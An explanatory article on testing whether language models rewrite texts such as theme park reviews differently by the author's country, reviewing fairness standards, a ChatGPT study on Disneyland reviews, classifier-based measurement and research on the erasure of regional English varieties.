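# Testing whether language models rewrite reviews differently depending on the reviewer's country

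## What would it mean for a rewrite to be biased by the reviewer's country?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to produce words that plausibly follow whatever text it receives. The text a user gives it is called the prompt. Rewriting is any task in which the model returns a new version of a given text, such as a simpler, more polished or more formal one. Many prompts ask the model to improve something the user has already written. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a billion people use language models, most often for help with writing.

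An invented review of a theme park might read, "Staff were polite but the queue for every ride was too much. Kindly carry your own water, prices inside are very high." A model told to correct the grammar might return, "The staff were polite, but the queue for every ride was too long. Please bring your own water, as prices inside are very high." Told to polish the review, it might return, "The staff were polite and the rides are popular, so expect a wait. Bringing your own water is a good way to save money." The grammar edit keeps both complaints but removes "kindly carry", which is ordinary in Indian English. The polished version also removes that phrase, and it turns the complaint about queues into a remark on the rides' popularity and the complaint about prices into a money-saving tip.

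A rewrite can be biased by country only in comparison with other rewrites. We can ask whether the model would have rewritten the same words differently if the author had been identified as British, or whether Indian reviewers regularly lose more in rewriting than British ones. Both questions treat country as a sensitive attribute, a characteristic of a person that should not affect how their text is treated. A model can do well on one question and badly on the other.

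### What "country" stands for

Nationality is legal membership of a state, and country of residence is where someone lives. A native language is one learned in early childhood, and a language variety is the form of a language that a community uses, such as Indian English or Taiwan Mandarin. A woman from Chennai may hold an Indian passport, live in Dubai, have Tamil as her native language and write Indian English. A website may show only "United Arab Emirates" beside her review. This is her reviewer location, which may match where she lives but need not match her nationality, native language or language variety.

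Researchers do not always separate a reviewer's country from the variety of English they write or whether they are a native speaker. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) describes Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English as "non-native English varieties", while Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) recruited native speakers of the same three varieties for *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*. The second usage is safer because many Singaporeans grow up speaking English. Other studies use country as a proxy for all the other categories, which is convenient and sometimes unavoidable. But a finding about Indian English may not hold for Indian citizens, many of whom write in other varieties or languages, and is even less likely to hold for everyone who posts a review from India.

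### How a model picks up an author's country

The text the model receives is its only source of information about the reviewer's country. The prompt can include a stated label, such as "Review by a visitor from India". The review can contain regional markers, which are words or constructions typical of one variety of a language, such as "queue" in British English. Its content can also indicate the country, through the place visited or details such as a flight from Melbourne or prices converted into rupees. The place visited is often a weak clue, because large parks attract foreign tourists, but a suburban swimming pool is a much stronger one.

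Language models can often infer a user's country from a single indirect cue. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, built conversations around users from ten countries and asked models from the Gemini, Qwen, Gemma and Llama families to name the country. The models scored near zero with no cues, about 80% with one cue, such as a purchase from the French retailer Fnac or a phone number in the French format, and nearly 100% with two. The same models were much worse at using this information when they responded, and often failed to give a temperature or distance in the unit customary in the user's country. Stating the country narrowed the gap for every family except Llama.

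Even if a model correctly guesses a reviewer's country, its rewrite may not depend on that guess, so an audit has to examine the rewrites themselves. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could recover the nationality assigned to a model's persona from the model's internal activity with 97% accuracy, but a sentence-by-sentence comparison of the generated academic prose found no significant differences between nationalities.

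A reviewer's country is hard to hide from a model. Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, gave models 440 English essays by native speakers of French, German, Italian or Spanish and asked which language each author had grown up with. They then added a name and address that pointed to the wrong language and told the models to ignore such clues. The F1 score of Llama-3.3-70B, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100, fell from 96.5 to 24.6. Deleting names and places beforehand brought it back to 95.6. When the false clue was instead a stereotyped remark, such as one about drinking espresso at the bar, deletion barely helped and the score stayed at 28.3. The task was guessing, not rewriting, but the same problem applies to rewriting. Telling a model to ignore origin or deleting place names does not reliably stop it from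 using content as a clue.

A model's behavior also depends on the kind of clue it gets. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that models showed more bias when told that someone spoke a dialect than when given text in dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversation and explicit labels as signals of race and gender, and found that they led to inconsistent conclusions about personalization and bias. A model that passes a bias test with labels could therefore still show bias in response to regional markers.

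Writers are unlikely to notice when their text lets a model infer their location. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed short texts to 240 people in the United States and asked which of eight personal attributes, including location, a model could infer. Participants did only slightly better than chance.

### Three ways a rewrite can harm its author

**A rewrite can lose the author's way of writing.** Navneet and colleagues open with a sentence from Indian office English, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest", which a model turns into "Please complete the task & respond promptly". The rewrite keeps the request but drops two idioms and a politeness formula that, they say, conveys respect for rank. They sort such markers into vocabulary ("prepone", to move something to an earlier time), politeness conventions ("kindly") and grammar ("discuss about").

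Another way to measure the loss is with a location classifier, a model trained to guess an author's country from the text. If its guesses get worse after rewriting, the rewrite has removed some regional signal. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found such a drop for native language in academic abstracts. Whether some countries' English loses more than others' has to be tested separately. The loss isn't a problem if the author asked for formal American English, but it is if the author asked only for clearer grammar or a website rewrote the text without asking.

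A rewrite can change the opinion a writer expressed. Abdulhai and colleagues had three commercial models edit 86 student essays on self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks of the cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, told to fix only the grammar, reversed the student's reason by writing that the drawbacks "do not outweigh the benefits", but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The study did not compare authors by country, so it does not show whose opinions are changed most often.

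The model may produce **a poorer rewrite** for reviewers from some countries, either because it misunderstands them more often or because it writes for them in a worse tone. *DialectLLM* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who asks for "red pants size medium", which means underwear to a British customer and trousers to an American. A model that assumes American usage will rewrite a British reviewer's complaint about underwear as a complaint about trousers.

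Fleisig and colleagues measured this kind of disparity by asking native speakers to rate replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to messages in ten varieties of English. Compared with replies to standard American and British English, replies to the other eight varieties were rated 9% worse on comprehension and 15% worse on condescension. Those models are now old, and they were answering messages rather than rewriting them, but comprehension and condescension are still the right categories to check.

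These harms can occur separately. The grammar edit of the theme park review removes some of the reviewer's voice but leaves her opinion intact. Another rewrite could keep "kindly" but drop the complaint about prices.

### Equal treatment and equal results

Let R(x, A) be a model's rewrite of text x when the prompt gives the reviewer's country as A. One standard of fairness, equal treatment, requires R(x, A) and R(x, B) to be the same for every text and every pair of countries, apart from the random variation that many models show even when given the same prompt twice. A label swap tests this by keeping the text fixed and changing only the stated country. Since models also react to trivial changes of wording, any difference has to be compared with a paraphrase baseline, the change in output caused by a harmless rewording of the input.

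The other standard requires that rewriting affect authors from country A and authors from country B equally on average, whatever they wrote. A model can fail this standard without being told anyone's country. For example, a model that replaces every "kindly" with "please" satisfies equal treatment, because identical texts always get identical rewrites. But it removes more from Indian authors' reviews than from those of Americans, who seldom write "kindly". If the developer then tells the model which authors are Indian and asks it to leave their phrasing alone, the results become more equal, but a British author who writes the same sentence as an Indian author now gets a different rewrite.

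Which standard is reasonable depends on whether the task requires knowing the reviewer's country. Correcting spelling or shortening a text almost never does, so it is hard to defend a rewrite that changes with the country label. The red pants example is different because the reviewer's country determines what "pants" means, and requiring identical rewrites would guarantee a mistake for some reviewers.

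It is fair to demand equal results across countries when the harm does not depend on what the author chose to say. For example, nobody's review should be misunderstood more often because of where they live. The demand is weaker when the original texts need different amounts of editing. If visitors from one country write longer reviews with more typing errors, a good editor will change them more. The test therefore needs a matched comparison, which compares reviews from different countries only when they share the same place, star rating and similar features. However, if matching also removes the regional markers that caused the unequal results, it hides the bias the test is meant to detect.

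Discrimination law draws much the same distinction, but it often doesn't cover nationality. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) prohibits both less favourable treatment on grounds of racial or ethnic origin and apparently neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good justification, but Article 3(2) excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. Article 9 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) restricts the processing of data revealing racial or ethnic origin and does not list nationality. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, defines national origin broadly in its *Guidelines on Discrimination Because of National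 Origin* (1980). The guidelines apply the principles of both disparate treatment and adverse impact, and treat citizenship requirements as a problem when they have the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. Because Title VII covers employment, it is more relevant to a model that rewrites job applications than to one that rewrites holiday reviews.

### Measuring the difference

Opinion is the easiest of the harms to put a number on. A sentiment scorer is a tool that assigns a text a number for how positive or negative it is, often from −1 to +1. Writing s for the score, the sentiment shift of a review is

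d = s(rewrite) − s(original)

A positive d means that the rewrite scores as more favourable than what the author wrote. The country gap between A and B is the difference between their average shifts:

country gap = (mean d for A) − (mean d for B)

Four invented reviews show the arithmetic.

| Review | Reviewer location | s(original) | s(rewrite) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | India | −0.40 | 0.00 | +0.40 |
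| 2 | India | +0.30 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| 3 | United Kingdom | −0.20 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| 4 | United Kingdom | +0.60 | +0.60 | 0.00 |

The Indian reviewers were less satisfied to begin with, and their original reviews average −0.05, against +0.20 for the United Kingdom. The rewrites average +0.25 in both countries, so rewriting erased the difference. The mean shift is +0.30 for India and +0.05 for the United Kingdom, which makes the country gap +0.25. Comparing only the rewrites would miss this gap and wrongly suggest that the model treats reviewers from both countries alike.

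The gap does not show why this happened. The harshest review in the table is by an Indian reviewer, so a model that softens harsh reviews whatever the reviewer's country would still shift the Indian average more. A test with real data would compare many more than four reviews, all starting from similar scores.

An average can also hide large changes that cancel out. Shifts of +0.30 and −0.30 have a mean of zero, although both rewrites changed the opinion expressed. And d doesn't measure much of what a rewrite can remove. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) compared the results of trained classifiers on messages before and after polishing. After polishing by Llama-3.1-8B, the classifiers kept only 42% of their ability to rank messages by hostility, while their ability to tell positive from negative was almost unchanged. A furious review and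 a mildly annoyed one can therefore become nearly indistinguishable while both still count as negative.

Researchers measured sentiment by country before they tested rewriting this way. In *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023) had GPT-2, a model from 2019, continue the phrase "The … people are" 100 times for each of 193 nationalities. The stories' average sentiment score was +0.375 for France and −0.728 for South Sudan. In *Quite Good, but Not Enough*, Zhu, Wang and Liu (2024) found that GPT-3.5 described 195 nationalities in mostly positive terms, with occasional negative passages when prompted for them. Both studies measured what models wrote about a nationality, so there was no author's original from which to calculate d.

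## What did rewriting Disneyland reviews with ChatGPT show?

Barker and Kazakov (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in Text Classification via Prompt-Based Text Transformation*, had ChatGPT rewrite Disneyland reviews by people from many countries, then measured how well a classifier could still predict each reviewer's country.

Barker and Kazakov were concerned about bias in automated decisions, and were not testing whether ChatGPT mistreats anyone. A program that screens job applications, for example, might learn to recognise the English of one group and mark its members down for it. If ChatGPT first rewrites everybody's text into a common style, the program has less information about which group each writer belongs to. The study therefore treats rewriting as a remedy and counts a loss of regional signal as success, though the same loss would harm a reviewer who wanted to keep her own voice.

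### How the experiment worked

The reviews come from a public dataset of about 42,000 TripAdvisor posts on the Disneyland parks in California, Paris and Hong Kong. Each entry includes the review text, star rating, month, park and reviewer's location. *Disneyland*, an online analysis of the same file, counts 162 locations after removing duplicates and incomplete entries. Barker and Kazakov sampled 10,000 reviews and gave them to gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model from 2023.

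They compared six versions of the text. The rewriting prompts had four purposes: to simplify, neutralise, localise or formalise it. The neutralising prompt asked for "neutral English", which belongs to no particular place. Localising usually means adapting a text to the usage of one place. Each kind of rewriting should make reviews from different countries more alike in style, but that style would differ by purpose.

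Barker and Kazakov trained two new location classifiers on each version of the reviews. One was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before. The other was a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word in both directions, so it can use word order. Because they retrained the classifiers on the rewrites, an unfamiliar style alone can't explain a drop in accuracy.

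They also checked meaning in two ways. They scored sentiment with VADER, which adds up fixed scores for individual words and adjusts them by a few rules, and they tested whether the text still predicted the star rating.

### Location became harder to guess

The most common location made up a quarter of the sample, so a program that always guessed that location would be right 25% of the time. The table compares the two classifiers' accuracy with this baseline.

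| Classifier | Original reviews | "Neutral English" rewrites | Fall (points) | Share of accuracy above 25% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 50.45% | 32.88% | 17.57 | 69% |
| BiLSTM | 44.96% | 33.32% | 11.64 | 58% |

The last column divides the fall in accuracy by the gap between the original accuracy and the baseline. For XGBoost, that is 17.57 / (50.45 − 25), or 69%. This is a better measure than the raw fall because rewriting can't be expected to push a sensible classifier much below 25%.

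After the rewriting, both classifiers score about eight points above the baseline. XGBoost drops further mainly because it started higher. The remaining eight points are probably not noise, because the sampling error would be about two points either way if a fifth of the reviews had been held back for testing. So the rewriting removed most, but not all, of the signal that these classifiers could use.

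Barker and Kazakov also looked at the words that tied reviews to locations, including "queue", "staff", "matterhorn" and "paris". "Queue" is a regional marker, and "staff" is at least partly one, but "matterhorn" is a ride at the California park, and "paris" usually means that the reviewer went to the Paris park. Replacing "queue" with "line" changes how the reviewer sounds, while dropping "Paris" removes a fact from the review. Both count as bias reduction in the accuracy figures, and Barker and Kazakov suggest that some prompts work better "by actively suppressing geographical indicators".

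They report that both checks on meaning came out well and that the core of the reviews survived. This is evidence against gross errors, because randomly turning furious reviews into delighted ones would have ruined the rating prediction.

However, a rating predictor could miss a consistent softening. If ChatGPT made every three-star review sound like a four-star review and every four-star review sound like a five-star one, a predictor trained on those rewrites would learn the new tone of each rating and do as well as before. Most of the ratings are also high. *Week 4*, a set of course notes on data visualisation that uses the same dataset, shows mostly four and five stars and an average of 3.96 even for Paris, the lowest-rated park. Always guessing a high rating would seldom be far wrong, so a trained predictor's score needs to be compared with that baseline. VADER could detect a general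 softening, within the limits of any scorer that counts words, but only a breakdown by country would show whose reviews ChatGPT softened most.

### Classifier accuracy is not a measure of equal treatment

The 33% accuracy is an average over all the locations in the sample, and Barker and Kazakov give no results by country, so we can't tell whether rewriting affected some countries more than others. Suppose that four countries supply equal numbers of reviews and that a classifier recognises half of the reviews from each. Rewriting might lower the accuracy to 33% for every country, or it might leave two countries at 50% and lower the other two to 16%. The overall accuracy would be 33% in both cases, but in the second the model would have removed the distinctive features of two countries' English and left the other two alone, which is the inequality an audit is meant to detect.

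The paper also doesn't report sentiment shifts by country, so the gap between countries can't be calculated. The experiment didn't include a label swap either, so it can't show whether ChatGPT would have rewritten the same review differently for a British author than for an Indian one.

The study tested whether rewriting could hide location from a classifier, and overall accuracy is a reasonable measure for that. But it would be a mistake to cite the result as evidence that ChatGPT rewrites reviews from all countries alike, or that it doesn't.

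### Did the rewrites simply contain less text?

Barker and Kazakov cut the original reviews to 100 words and capped the rewrites at 50 tokens. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, and it averages about three quarters of a word in English, so 50 tokens is fewer than 40 words. For any review that reached the 100-word limit, the classifier had less than half as much text after rewriting.

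This could matter a lot, because a single word often gives a location away. If a 100-word review contains one such word, equally likely to be anywhere in it, keeping only the first 38 words removes that word 62% of the time, even without a language model. The comparison is rough because ChatGPT condenses a text instead of cutting off its end, but 62% is uncomfortably close to the 58% and 69% in the table.

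One review in the dataset, by a visitor to Hong Kong from the United Arab Emirates, shows what length limits do. The writer mentions having to "queue" for 45 minutes after about 80 words. The hundredth word falls in a sentence that turns from praise to complaint: "I felt a bit underwhelmed with choice of rides and attractions". Everything after that sentence is lost to the cut, including the small castle, the decent food and the verdict that it was a great day out. A rewrite of under 40 words would have to drop much more, and the wait is an obvious candidate. (The review is also a reminder that "queue" doesn't prove that a writer is British.)

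Malik and Awan (2026) avoided this problem in a similar experiment, reported in *The Assistant Erased You*. They trained programs to recognise authors from their writing, then tested them on messages that an AI assistant had rewritten. They kept the messages at their natural length, 190 words on average with a limit of 400, because shortening a text makes its author harder to identify whether or not anyone rewrites it. They also warn that an assistant given a cut-off fragment partly reconstructs the missing text, which further distorts the comparison.

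Barker and Kazakov report that rating prediction held up after rewriting, which is some evidence that the rewrites weren't too short to carry information. Shortening could still have made location much harder to predict, because a regional marker may occur only once in a review, while satisfaction tends to show throughout and will usually survive in a 40-word version.

A length-matched control would show how much of XGBoost's 17.57-point drop in accuracy comes from the change in review length. A researcher would cut each original review to the length of its rewrite, then train and test the same classifiers on the shortened originals, using the same split of reviews. If XGBoost scored 45% on them, length would account for 5.45 points of the drop, and ChatGPT's changes to wording and content would account for the other 12 or so. If it scored 35%, length would account for nearly all of the drop.

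Cutting always removes the end of a review, where people often put their verdict, so it would be wise to repeat the test with a passage of the right length taken from a random position. Another useful test would be to lift the 50-token cap and ask the model to keep each review at its original length. If accuracy still falls to about 33%, length doesn't explain the drop. All of this would take little work, since only the last test needs new rewrites.

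### The park gives the reviewer away

A classifier may be able to infer a reviewer's country from the park they reviewed, without relying on their English, because people mostly visit the nearest Disneyland. *Week 4* gives the most common reviewer locations for each park.

| Park | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 12,335 | 1,019 | 2,447 |
| Paris | 1,330 | 7,992 | 595 |
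| Hong Kong | 877 | not in the top five | 1,634 |

Among American and British reviews of the California and Paris parks, guessing that California reviewers are American and Paris reviewers are British is right 90% of the time. If we also guess that Hong Kong reviewers are Australian, the rule is right for 21,961 of the 42,636 reviews (52%) in the whole dataset, with all its locations. Always guessing the United States would be right for 34%.

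The 52% can't be compared directly with XGBoost's 50.45%. The most common location supplied only 25% of Barker and Kazakov's sample, so the sample must have been more evenly spread across locations than the full dataset. But country and park would still be linked in an evenly spread sample. With equal numbers of American, British and Australian reviews, the three-part rule would be right about two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third by chance.

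The classifiers saw only the text, but the text often names the park, a ride or the nearby city. The telling words include "matterhorn" and "paris", which suggests that the classifiers used such clues. Some unknown part of the 50.45% therefore reflects where people went on holiday rather than how they write.

Malik and Awan's results suggest that most of this should survive rewriting if the rewrite is long enough. They tested personal blogs and news articles by journalists who each covered one subject. LUAR, a program built to recognise writing style, correctly identified who wrote 81.5% of the blog posts before heavy rewriting and 15% afterwards. For the news articles, it scored 71% before and 70% after, because each journalist could be identified by subject and rewriting didn't change the subject. A test that used only function words such as "the" and "of" did much worse on the rewritten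 news, which shows that the journalists' style had not survived.

A Disneyland reviewer is in much the same position as those journalists, with the park in place of the subject. If full-length rewriting had kept every mention of the park, location accuracy should have held up fairly well, but it lost more than half of its margin over the baseline. Most likely, many mentions of the park disappeared, either because the "neutral English" prompt discouraged them or because they didn't fit into 50 tokens. This is an inference from a different model and a different kind of text, but it suggests that rewriting removed content as well as dialect.

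Using reviews of only one park would help show how much of the classifier's accuracy comes from dialect. The California park has enough reviews to take 1,000 each from the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, which would give four equal groups and the same 25% baseline. The classifier could no longer use the park to guess the reviewer's country, but it could still use a remark about a long flight or a comparison with Disneyland Paris. The researcher would therefore also want to mask place names and repeat the test with function words alone.

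### A model told to hide something often leaves traces

Barker and Kazakov's prompts targeted style. A more direct approach is to tell the model what to hide. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2024) tried this with sentiment in *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?* They asked GPT-4 and the smaller Mistral 7B to rewrite 2,000 Amazon reviews, about half positive and half negative, so that nobody could tell which were which, while keeping all other information.

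The researchers tried one prompt with three worked examples and another that had the model first list the parts of the review that expressed sentiment, then rewrite the review without them. As in the Disneyland study, they trained one classifier on the original reviews and another on the rewrites. They also trained classifiers to guess the product category, to check that the models had not simply removed most of the content.

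| Version of the reviews | Sentiment guessed correctly | Product category guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.5% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4, plain paraphrase | 89.9% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4, three examples | 82.4% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4, list then rewrite | 75.7% | 94.5% |
| Mistral 7B, list then rewrite | 84.1% | 95.3% |
| Human editors, list then rewrite | 80.0% | 84.2% |

Random guessing would be about 50% accurate. GPT-4's best attempt removed only a third of the classifier's accuracy above that level, even though the model was told exactly what to remove. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues note that people found some of GPT-4's rewrites hard to classify, so a text can look neutral to a reader and still contain a pattern that a classifier detects. The human editors did no better, but they edited only 152 reviews, and the margin of error on their score is more than 14 points.

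ChatGPT seemed to hide location much more thoroughly without being told to, perhaps partly because location sits in a few words while sentiment is spread through the whole review. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues chose sentiment because it is hard to remove, and they expect information that sits in one place, such as a name or an address, to be easier. The 50-token cap may also explain the difference. When GPT-4 simply reworded the reviews (the paraphrase row), sentiment and product category remained as easy to guess as before, so rewording does not in general make a text harder to classify.

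One technique, mean projection, did remove nearly all the sentiment. It turns each review into a list of numbers and subtracts the direction in which positive and negative reviews differ. Accuracy at classifying sentiment fell to 52.4%, while the product category remained as recognisable as in the originals. This could help someone building a screening program, but not a website that wants to publish the reviews, because people can't read the resulting numbers.

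A company that tells its model to remove all signs of the author's country shouldn't assume the instruction worked. Before promising anyone that the signs are gone, it should train a new classifier on the rewritten reviews to test whether they still reveal the country.

### The 2023 version and newer models

Barker and Kazakov posted the first version of the study in May 2023 as *ChatGPT as a Text Simplification Tool to Remove Bias* (2023), revised it that June, and replaced it in September 2025 with the version that appeared in the proceedings of a language technology conference in Bulgaria. The first abstract describes only simplification, on the theory that it should "standardise language to one way of speaking", and reports that accuracy at predicting the sensitive attribute fell "by up to 17%". The current version adds the other kinds of prompt, and the figures in the table above are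 for "neutral English". A reader who sees the 17% cited would need to check which version it comes from and whether it means percentage points, because a fall from 50.45% to 32.88% is 17.57 percentage points, or a 35% relative drop.

The conclusions also became stronger, from calling the results "promising" in the 2023 abstract to calling rewriting "a practical and generalisable approach" in the 2025 one. The later claim is hard to support with one dataset and one rewriting model, which was already more than two years old when the 2025 paper came out.

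Nobody seems to have repeated the Disneyland experiment with a newer model. Related tests suggest that newer models also flatten writing. Malik and Awan found that heavy rewriting cut LUAR's accuracy on blogs by 58.5 points with GPT-4o-mini and 60.5 with Gemini Flash. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) tested whether rewritten personal narratives could be matched to their originals by style. In one version of the test, 15.7% of GPT-5.4's rewrites were matched correctly, compared with 2.3% of Claude's and 0.3% of Gemini's. Both studies concern individual style and don't compare countries.

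The closest study to a replication tests native language instead of country. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to guess the native language behind 450 essays by learners of English, 50 from each of nine native languages. They first masked names, places and nationalities, which removes clues such as "paris". GPT-4o was right for 88.9% of the original essays, but for only 28.7% after GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased them. Qwen3.6-Plus's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 25.3%. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* also found a fall for academic abstracts. The direction of Barker and Kazakov's result therefore probably holds for models other than gpt-3.5-turbo and for clues subtler than the name of a park. However, learner essays contain errors that a fluent Australian or Indian reviewer would not make, so the size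 of the fall may be different for reviews.

Uluslu and colleagues also varied how heavily the essays were edited, which may be their most useful result for anyone who runs a review site. When human experts corrected only the grammar, GPT-4o still correctly guessed the writer's native language for 85.1% of the essays. When a specialised program made the corrections, the figure was 84.2%. But accuracy dropped to 64.9% when GPT-4o-mini was simply asked to correct the grammar, with no limit on how much it could change, and it rephrased sentences that contained no mistakes.

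## Does rewriting erase some countries' English more than others'?

The Disneyland experiment couldn't show whose English ChatGPT changed most. Experiments that separate authors by group suggest that models erase British English from academic writing especially easily. Researchers have shown that many regional markers disappear from Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, but they have hardly tested whether American writers lose fewer of theirs.

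### Frozen and retrained classifiers

A researcher can use a location classifier on rewritten reviews in two ways. One is to train it on the original reviews and apply it to the rewrites without further training, which tests whether the old regional markers survive. The other is to train a new classifier on the rewrites, which tests whether they contain any pattern, old or new, that reveals the author's country.

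These tests can give different results. Suppose that 60 of 100 Indian reviews contain "kindly" and none contain "please", while 10 of 100 American reviews contain "please" and none contain "kindly". A simple classifier trained on these reviews labels a review Indian if it contains "kindly" and American otherwise. It labels 60 Indian and 100 American reviews correctly, or 80%. A language model then changes every "kindly" to "please". The frozen classifier now labels all 200 reviews American and scores 50%, the same as chance. A retrained classifier labels reviews with "please" Indian and the rest American. It gets 60 Indian and 90 American reviews right, or 75%.

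Rewriting removed a word distinctive to the Indian reviewers, but anyone with enough rewrites to study can still identify most of them. The frozen score matters more to a reviewer who wants to keep her voice, and the retrained score to one who wants to hide where she is from. With enough data, a retrained classifier should do at least as well as a frozen one, because it can relearn any marker that survived. A low frozen score therefore doesn't prove that the signal is gone. Barker and Kazakov avoided this problem by retraining their classifiers.

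A frozen classifier can also make comparisons between countries misleading. Recall is the share of a country's reviews that the classifier labels correctly. In the example, recall for American reviews is 100% both before and after rewriting, even though the classifier detects nothing American, because "United States" is its default label. The problem shows up in precision, the share of reviews with a given label that come from that country. For the American label, precision falls from 71% (100 of 140 reviews) before rewriting to 50% (100 of 200) afterwards.

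### British English in academic abstracts

In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano applied frozen classifiers to abstracts of computational linguistics papers by speakers of American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. For each of these eight groups, they took 50 abstracts from each of three periods: up to 2015, 2016 to 2022, and 2023 to 2025. GPT-4o, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B rewrote the abstracts under three prompts, which ranged from proofreading to a full rewrite for a high-quality publication. The researchers built one classifier from Qwen and another from Gemma, and did not use either one on rewrites by the same model.

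The group labels are guesses based on authors' names and workplaces. Utami and Sasano had a language model list the two countries each author's name most likely came from, and kept only authors who worked in one of those two. A paper's first, second and last authors also had to match by country. "British English" therefore means papers whose main authors work in Britain and have names the model associates with Britain, which may exclude a Londoner with a Bengali surname.

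The table gives the Qwen classifier's results for the oldest abstracts, before and after GPT-4o rewrote them. The last two columns, calculated from the published recall and precision, show how many of the 400 abstracts received each label. The figures after rewriting are approximate because they average over the three prompts.

| Group | Recall before | Recall after | Abstracts given this label before | Abstracts given this label after |
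|---|---|---|---|---|
| American English | 70.0% | 76.7% | 58 | 114 |
| British English | 56.0% | 11.3% | 43 | 19 |
| French | 64.0% | 26.0% | 41 | 24 |
| German | 70.0% | 48.7% | 52 | 49 |
| Italian | 82.0% | 46.0% | 59 | 39 |
| Chinese | 92.0% | 52.7% | 55 | 29 |
| Japanese | 72.0% | 42.0% | 45 | 39 |
| Korean | 76.0% | 76.7% | 47 | 86 |

The classifier recognised 28 of the 50 British abstracts before rewriting and fewer than six afterwards, a loss of 80%, compared with 59% for French and 30% for German. British recall also fell in all three periods with every other pairing of rewriter and classifier. A likely reason is that British and American academic English differ mainly in a few spellings and word choices. A model that changes "modelling" to "modeling" and "colour" to "color" may remove most of what the classifier relied on, while a French author's habits of sentence structure are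 spread through the whole abstract.

The rise in American recall is about three more abstracts out of 50, which is well within sampling error. Precision for the American label fell from 60.3% to 33.6%, so about two-thirds of the rewrites that the classifier labeled American were of abstracts by non-American authors.

### Do rewrites drift towards American English?

In Utami and Sasano's table, American recall after GPT-4o rewriting rose for the two older periods but fell from 80.0% to 72.7% for 2023 to 2025. They nevertheless write that it rises in every period, and take this as a sign that other groups' abstracts now pass for American. When the Gemma classifier labelled the same rewrites, American recall fell in all three periods.

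Recall for American abstracts doesn't show what happened to abstracts from other countries. The number of abstracts given each label is more informative. After rewriting, the number labelled American rose from 58 to about 114, and the number labelled Korean rose from 47 to about 86. With the Gemma classifier, the Korean label gained more than the American one, and for the newest abstracts that classifier labelled about 222 of the 400 rewrites Korean. These classifiers probably default to "American" and "Korean" when the features they learned are missing, since GPT-4o is unlikely to make British and Italian authors' abstracts read as if Koreans had written them.

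The rewrites may also have a style of their own that resembles some of the Korean abstracts in the training data. Utami and Sasano found that, in the original abstracts, European authors' use of "a", "an" and "the" dropped sharply after 2022, towards levels once typical of East Asian authors. They interpret this as a move towards a style that language models tend to produce, which differs from the English of native speakers. If GPT-4o's rewrites have this style too, a classifier trained on older abstracts could easily misclassify them as Korean.

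"American" is partly the classifier's default guess, so its recall could have stayed stable even if American authors lost as many of their markers as British authors did. Comparing British authors with French, German and Italian authors is fairer, since the classifier didn't use any of those labels more often after rewriting. Retraining the classifier on the rewrites could test whether British and American abstracts remain distinguishable, but the study didn't do this.

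How models are built provides better evidence of an American default. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms and counted them in language models' training data. American forms were more common in all six large collections of general text and in all 21 datasets used for later training, such as examples of good answers. They also gave ten models pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form, and every model assigned the British version a lower probability on average. This could affect rewriting, because a model tends to choose the more probable word.

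Later training also makes models less likely to match a user's English. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, sent the same requests in several varieties of English to successive versions of open models. They used a scale from 0, where the replies don't differ between varieties, to 1, where they differ as much as the requests do. OLMo-2-7B's score for British spelling fell from 0.171, when it had only been trained to continue text, to 0.058 after training on people's preferences between replies. Its score for African American English grammar fell from 0.022 to nearly zero.

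The final scores are low for every variety, but Kou and colleagues found that preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. They found this in ten model families, after adjusting for how likely each reply already was. An audit that tests only British and American reviews could therefore miss larger losses in other varieties. These results are for replies, though, and the researchers deliberately ignored any wording copied from the request. A model editing a review could leave the reviewer's wording in place.

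### American authors lose part of their style too

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. They scored each text's complexity, using features such as range of vocabulary, and measured the variance of the scores. When prompted to rephrase or correct the text, the models reduced the variance in 11 of 12 combinations of model, prompt and source. The variance halved when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories.

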